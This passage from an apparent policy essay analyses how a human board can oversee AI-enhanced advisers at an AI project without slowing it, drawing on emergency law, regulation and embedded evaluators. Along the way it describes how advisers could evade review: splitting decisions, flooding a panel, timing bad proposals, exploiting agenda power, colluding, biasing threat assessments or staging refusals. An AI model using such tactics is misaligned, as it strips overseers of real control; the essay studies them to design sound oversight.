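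*Emergencies and political change*, a reply to a critic, argues that making an emergency exception permanent is not always bad, because a crisis can free a government from outdated arrangements that nobody could otherwise reform. France's permanent 2017 law required a judge's approval, which the emergency itself had not. An exception may also survive because it proved useful, as when video hearings saved some people a journey to court.

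Their argument refutes the claim that every exception becomes permanent. It is weaker against the narrower claim that an exception tends to stay when one person can renew it, the threat has no visible end and whoever ends the exception could be blamed. Those conditions provide the mechanism they ask for, and their best counterexamples come from wars that ended in a surrender. The argument from usefulness also depends on people being able to judge the results. A project that waived approval for three years without a disaster might conclude that its board had been unnecessary, but an adviser waiting for a more important decision would have left the same record.

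### Rising majorities

Ackerman (2004) proposes in *The Emergency Constitution* to make renewal harder over time. A president could act alone for a week or two after an attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60 per cent for another two months, and 70 per cent for two more. After that, every two-month extension would need 80 per cent. A minority could eventually end the emergency without proving that the danger was over. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can approve the first extension but later ones need 60 per cent.

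The French votes give a rough idea of how this might work:

| Vote in the National Assembly | Votes for and against | Share in favour | Share needed under Ackerman's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 551–6 | 99% | Majority |
| February 2016 | 212–31 | 87% | 60% |
| May 2016 | 46–20 | 70% | 80% |
| July 2016, after Nice | 489–26 | 95% | 80% |
| December 2016 | 288–32 | 90% | 80% |
| July 2017 | 137–13 | 91% | 80% |

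Only the May vote would have failed. Few deputies attended because nobody doubted the outcome, and more supporters would presumably have come if 80 per cent had been necessary. Even if the emergency had ended then, the Nice attack would have justified a new one seven weeks later. Rising majorities therefore work much better when support is already fading than when nearly everyone is afraid.

*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2011) replies directly to Ackerman. One difficulty with Ackerman's scheme is that a legislature would have to adopt it. If it did so by ordinary law, a frightened majority could repeal it just when it began to matter. A private project could avoid this more easily by writing the rule into its charter before any race became close and giving the power to amend it to someone other than the board.

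On the nine-member board described earlier, the exception would need five votes for the first two months, then six, then seven, and eight from the seventh month on. Any two members could then end the exception and restore the approval requirement. That protects the project from a complacent majority, but it would also let two mistaken members slow the project down during a real emergency. A higher majority also doesn't help much if all nine members share the same blind spots.

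### When the emergency is a race

Suppose the project's rule lets its advisers act without approval whenever a rival is less than six months behind. In a close race a rival is nearly always that close, so the board would nearly always be suspended. Like the Iran emergency, such a rule treats a lasting condition as an event. A rule that lets advisers shut down an escaping model while the board is asleep is different, because the escape is over within hours and the board can then take over again.

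The exception might also prolong the race that justifies it. If the project moves faster without approval, its rivals may drop their own reviews to keep up, leaving the gap between them as small as before. Each side would then have real evidence that its emergency was continuing. This is close to Jackson's warning, although nobody would need to invent a threat.

An obvious rule to consider for advisers is that an exception lapses automatically unless the board renews it. This would at least force the board to look at the question again, but its effect would depend on how the board votes. If each monthly renewal had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing, roughly the annual renewal rate for the American emergencies, there would be a 54 per cent chance that the exception was still in force after a year. But monthly votes on the same question can quickly become routine, which would push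 the chance of renewal towards 100 per cent.

The board would also have to know whether the race was still close. Members of the public could see floodwater recede or hospitals empty, but the enhanced advisers may be the only people on the project with enough expertise to judge a rival's progress in AI research. They would also lose authority if the emergency ended. This could bias their assessment even if they didn't lie, because evidence about a secretive rival is usually ambiguous, and people who work under an exception may sincerely come to believe that they need it.

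Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Some of the most alarming estimates came from the US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles. Intelligence forecasts had allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but in September 1961 analysts with new satellite photographs put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The photographs provided evidence that did not depend on the Air Force's judgement. Satellites can also photograph a rival's data centres but not its research ideas, and a project would want enhanced advisers to interpret the few clues that leak out.

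## Designs that keep approval fast and real

A project has less reason to suspend its board in an emergency if ordinary approval is already quick. Most ways to speed up approval involve reviewing fewer decisions or starting each review earlier, and all of them give somebody a new way to bypass the board.

### Reviewing only what is hard to undo

The simplest way to save time is to sort decisions by how hard they would be to reverse. Hard-to-reverse decisions, such as publication, would still wait for approval, but reversible ones, such as allocating computers, would not. An opinion article on military AI in The Cipher Brief recommends this kind of sorting and adds a second test, whether the effects stay contained. Repairing a flaw in an isolated computer system passes both tests, so having a person check the repair first mostly adds delay.

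Sorting fails when many reversible steps add up to an irreversible one. Advisers might move 5 per cent of the computers away from a safety project every month. The board could undo any single move within a day, but after a year the project's staff would have left.

A board can guard against this by approving a range of action in advance. It might let advisers move up to 10 per cent of the computers in any quarter, as long as safety research keeps at least 30 per cent. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which must approve construction that fills in wetlands or streams, similarly issues general permits for common types of small project and examines larger ones individually. David Sunding and David Zilberman found in 2002 that applicants spent an average of 788 days getting an individual permit and 313 days getting permission under a general one. Part of the difference is because projects under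 general permits are smaller. Approving a range in advance can therefore still involve a long wait if officials have to confirm that each project falls inside it.

Applicants can also divide a large project into small ones. A pipeline may cross hundreds of streams, and the Corps has applied its size limit to each separate crossing rather than to the whole pipeline. Advisers could split a decision the same way, so the board should limit the total change over a period as well as the size of each step.

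### Reviewers who work beside the researchers

If the board investigates alongside the advisers from the start, approval could take a few hours at the end of an experiment, instead of the weeks needed to read about it afterward. AI companies began trying part of this idea in autumn 2026, but their outside evaluators can't approve or refuse anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for starting early, because outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, but the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier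 in development.

The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, but on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

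OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They may see material including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. In a later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because both have trade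 secrets to protect.

A project's own board would have less trouble with trade secrets, but it could easily run short of time and expertise. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Lay reviewers working alongside enhanced advisers would also need helpers and would have to decide how far to trust them.

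Banks have had resident supervisors for much longer. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors than banks of similar size elsewhere. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans and did not grow more slowly. This is encouraging, but supervisors seldom approve individual loans, so it doesn't show that banks could need approval without slowing down. Supervisors also miss problems, as in 2012, when a single trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion while one regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank.

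Reviewers who share an office with the advisers may start to see problems as they do, or hesitate to embarrass them. Reviewers may also have money at stake. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents to protect their attention. Rotation could also stop reviewers from becoming too loyal, but some of the time saved would be lost while each newcomer learned the work.

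Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. A board could give its embedded reviewers some influence by letting any one of them pause a decision for two days while the full board looks at it.

### What silence means at a deadline

A standing panel, always on call, can promise an answer within three days. This limits the wait and saves the time needed to assemble a board. The project then needs a rule for when the panel doesn't answer in time.

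Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. The 60-day rule had kept thalidomide off the market only because one reviewer withstood more than a year of pressure. Later in 1962, Congress barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA explicitly approved it.

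Suppose advisers submit 100 recommendations, ten of them bad, and the panel decides 80 in time. If the other 20 are typical, treating silence as consent approves two bad recommendations, while treating it as refusal blocks 18 good ones. Treating silence as consent may therefore be better for small decisions. But the undecided recommendations won't be typical if a dishonest adviser can flood the panel and time a bad one to arrive last. Flooding doesn't get that recommendation approved if silence means refusal, but panel members can then block a proposal by staying away, without giving a reason.

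Counting a panel's silence as refusal is not always cautious either. If advisers recommend shutting down a dangerous training run, this rule leaves it running. A better rule would specify what happens to the system until the panel answers. An unreleased model would stay unreleased, and a suspect training run would stay off. Panels may also review less carefully near a deadline, as drug regulators seem to, so a panel should be able to take one short extension if it publishes the reason.

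### Acting first and confirming later

Advisers could also act immediately if each action lapses on a set date unless the board confirms it. This removes the initial wait, and the board doesn't need the resolve to reverse an action, because the action lapses if the board does nothing.

The US attorney general can use a power like this to start urgent surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order. The government must apply to a court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected as evidence. This removes much of the reward for abusing the power. A project would find it harder to remove the reward, because it could delete the results of an unapproved experiment but couldn't make its advisers forget them.

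The lapse also depends on who decides whether the time limit applies. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end American involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the period. When the 60 days ran out during the 2011 air campaign in Libya, President Obama's administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" and continued it until the campaign ended that October.

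### Paid opponents and fewer proposals

A board can review faster if someone else looks for the errors. A project might pay a second team of enhanced advisers to oppose the first, and have both write their cases at the same time. In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why two opposed teams can work better than one neutral investigator. An investigator whose reward depends on changing the decision has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because the findings may cancel out. If each team is rewarded when the evidence favours its side, both have a reason to look.

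The debate experiments suggest that hearing both sides helps a judge, but only modestly. If three of a dozen advisers did nothing but oppose the others' proposals, the project would lose a quarter of its enhanced researchers. The two teams might also collude, since all the advisers would gain from a weaker board.

Opponents can also object too much. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hard-liners, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet strength. Team B found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. To discourage such objections, the project could pay opponents only for finding errors that later evidence or an outside expert confirms.

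Limiting the number of recommendations also shortens the queue. In the earlier queueing example, cutting submissions from 9.5 a week to 5 reduces the average wait from two weeks to one working day. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead scientist to six grant applications a year. One scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools had written some of the applications.

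If the number of proposals is capped, advisers will drop their least valuable ones, as intended, but they may also combine several into one. They might hold back a warning to leave room for a project they favour, so warnings and requests to stop should not count towards the cap.

### Yes or no on a whole package

The United States has long used quick votes on packages that legislators can't amend. Under a procedure called fast track, which Congress created in 1974, the president negotiates a trade agreement and then submits a bill to implement it. Neither house may amend the bill or debate it for more than 20 hours, and both must vote within 90 legislative days. Congress had earlier refused to implement parts of a 1967 tariff agreement, which made other countries doubt whether American negotiators could keep their promises.

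Congress has passed every fast-track agreement that reached a final vote, although the House approved one with Central American countries in 2005 by only 217 to 215. The votes are still a real check. In 2008 President Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia against the wishes of House leaders, and the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable. Congress approved the agreement three and a half years later, after Colombia had promised better protection for trade unionists. Committees also propose changes to a draft in practice sessions before the president submits it. Much of their influence comes at that stage, so approval takes longer than the formal 90 days.

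A vote without amendments gives the proposer *agenda power*, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled in 1978. Suppose safety research gets 10 per cent of a project's computers. The board wants 40 per cent, and the advisers want at least 70. If the board cares only about how far the result is from 40, it will accept any share between 10 and 70, because the current share is 30 points from 40. The advisers can therefore propose 69 and win. If the board could amend the proposal, it would choose 40.

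The proposer gains more power as the result of refusal gets worse. If safety research had no computers, the board would accept anything below 80 per cent. In a race, advisers could often truthfully say that refusal would leave the project in a bad position, and the board would then accept packages far from what it prefers.

Military base closures used a slightly different design. Almost every member of Congress wanted to protect the bases in their own district, and the Pentagon closed hardly any major ones between 1977 and 1988. Congress then set up a series of independent commissions. In the later rounds, the Pentagon proposed a list, a commission amended it, and the president accepted or returned the whole list. An accepted list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. Congress never did, and the five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 sites.

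The last round of base closures took about six months from the Pentagon's list to legal effect. The commission rejected or significantly changed 26 of 190 recommendations and kept open a large shipyard in Maine and a submarine base in Connecticut. But neither the commission nor Congress caught how much the plan would cost. The Government Accountability Office later found that the cost had grown from $21 billion to $35 billion, and that expected savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to $10 billion.

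An AI project could copy this division of work. A small committee with time and expert staff would amend a package, and the full board would then vote on it within days. Unlike Congress, the board should have to approve the package explicitly if it contains anything the project cannot undo.

### A rule that rivals also follow

None of these designs helps much against a rival with equally able advisers and no board. A rule that bound both sides could remove that disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law for the leading AI companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the law would make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, and would let the government block unsafe models. Safety work would be exempt from the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para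 frenar la IA de frontera*.

A six-week board review would fit within a 60-day waiting period, so it would add no delay. A company whose board signed off in an afternoon would still have to wait the full 60 days, so it would gain little from a token review. Outsiders can also check whether 60 days have passed much more easily than how carefully a board thought.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it lasts 14 days, four weeks less than a six-week review. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company may be willing to wait 60 days instead of 14 if its rivals have to wait too.

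A national law would not bind foreign rivals and could increase the global risk of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader late in development, so the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. An agreement between the two countries avoids this but depends on cheap monitoring. In the paper's main example, halving the cost of monitoring would let the countries sustain a pause until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, while doubling it would rule out a pause from the start.

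### Telling real approval from nominal

The Cipher Brief describes a close parallel to lay ratification. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain cloud systems for the US government, and hired Americans, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. If a board doesn't understand what it approves, its approval protects nobody, however fast it is, so the project needs ways to test the board's understanding.

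One test is to plant bad proposals and count how many the board catches. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-rays of real luggage. The screener learns immediately whether the object was fake. This measures screeners' attention to the screen, but weapons can get through a checkpoint in other ways. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Planted proposals should therefore go through the whole process, including the board's staff and outside experts, and some should contain the kind of flaw that a hostile adviser would hide. The opposing team could write the proposals, and someone would have to withdraw them before they took effect.

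Important decisions are too rare for this test to give quick results. If a board catches 12 of 20 planted proposals, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. At two planted proposals a year, the board would need a decade to get even that estimate. It could get more practice by reviewing old recommendations, provided its members have never seen them and don't know how they turned out.

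Time spent on each case is easier to measure. A very short time can show that approval is nominal, as it did for doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. But a long time doesn't show that approval is real, because a member can leave a file open for hours without understanding it.

Refusal rates are harder to interpret. Suppose advisers have 80 good ideas and 20 bad ones. A strict board would catch every bad idea, so the advisers drop 18 of them but submit the other two, mistaking them for good ones. The board refuses 2 of 82 proposals, or 2.4 per cent. With a lax board, the advisers submit all 100 ideas and the board happens to catch two bad ones, or 2 per cent. The refusal rates are almost equal, but 18 bad ideas take effect under the lax board and none under the strict one. A log of abandoned ideas, with reasons, would help to distinguish the two boards if the advisers kept it honestly.

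Amendments, as well as refusals, give some evidence of whether reviewers are scrutinising proposals. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 government applications between 1979 and 2012. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote in 2013 that about 24 per cent of applications over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions. That is good evidence that the judges read the applications. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign, all of which the court had approved. The judges could question what was in an application but depended on the FBI for the facts, much as a lay board would depend on its advisers.

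The most convincing evidence that approval is real is a refusal that the project obeyed even though doing so reduced its lead. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one example, and the long delay to the Colombia agreement is another. Advisers could stage a refusal by submitting something they didn't mind losing, so a refusal is stronger evidence when the project gave up more of its lead. A new board may not have faced such a case yet, and outsiders should then treat its authority as unproven.

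### A redesigned year

The project described earlier made 40 irreversible decisions a year on its critical path and waited three days for each. Suppose the board finds that it can set limits in advance for 24 of them, such as which partners may receive which kinds of data. Embedded reviewers follow another ten. The last six, which include releases and publications, get more time than before.

| Type of review | Decisions | Wait for each | Total wait |
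|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a range approved in advance | 24 | None | 0 days |
| Alongside the work | 10 | Half a day | 5 days |
| Full review | 6 | 7 days | 42 days |
| All decisions | 40 | – | 47 days |

The total wait falls from 120 days to 47. On the earlier assumptions, a six-month lead would last almost four years instead of 18 months, even though the most important decisions now get more than twice as much time.

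But more errors may get through. Suppose 5 per cent of decisions are bad, and the board used to catch half of them, so one bad decision took effect each year. Under the new schedule, the board catches none of the bad decisions in the pre-approved range, half of those reviewed while the work goes on, and 70 per cent of those that get a full week. About 1.5 bad decisions now take effect each year. The new schedule is safer only if the limits keep the extra errors small.

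Most of the risk therefore now lies in the rule that sorts which decisions need approval. The operator of an American nuclear plant, for example, may change the plant without prior approval if it judges that the change meets criteria set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Southern California Edison used this process for most of its replacement of the steam generators at the San Onofre plant. Tubes in the new generators wore out far too quickly because the manufacturer had miscalculated the steam flow. One leaked in January 2012, and the company closed the plant permanently the following year. A full review might have missed the error, but the decision that most of the work didn't need prior approval gave the regulator less chance to find it.

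Enhanced advisers should not control the sorting rule, since whoever controls it can avoid review by calling a decision routine. They could ask for more review than the rule requires, and so could any board member or embedded reviewer. Moving a type of decision into the pre-approved range should need a full review. The board also has a reason to widen that range, because it would then have less to read. A separate body, such as the trustees who hold the project's charter, should therefore have to agree to any such move.

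Someone also has to check how people apply the rule. The board could pick 6 of the 24 pre-approved decisions at random each year and review them afterwards, which would not delay the project. Each wrongly sorted decision would have a one in four chance of being reviewed. If the board found one, it could suspend that part of the range until it corrected the rule.
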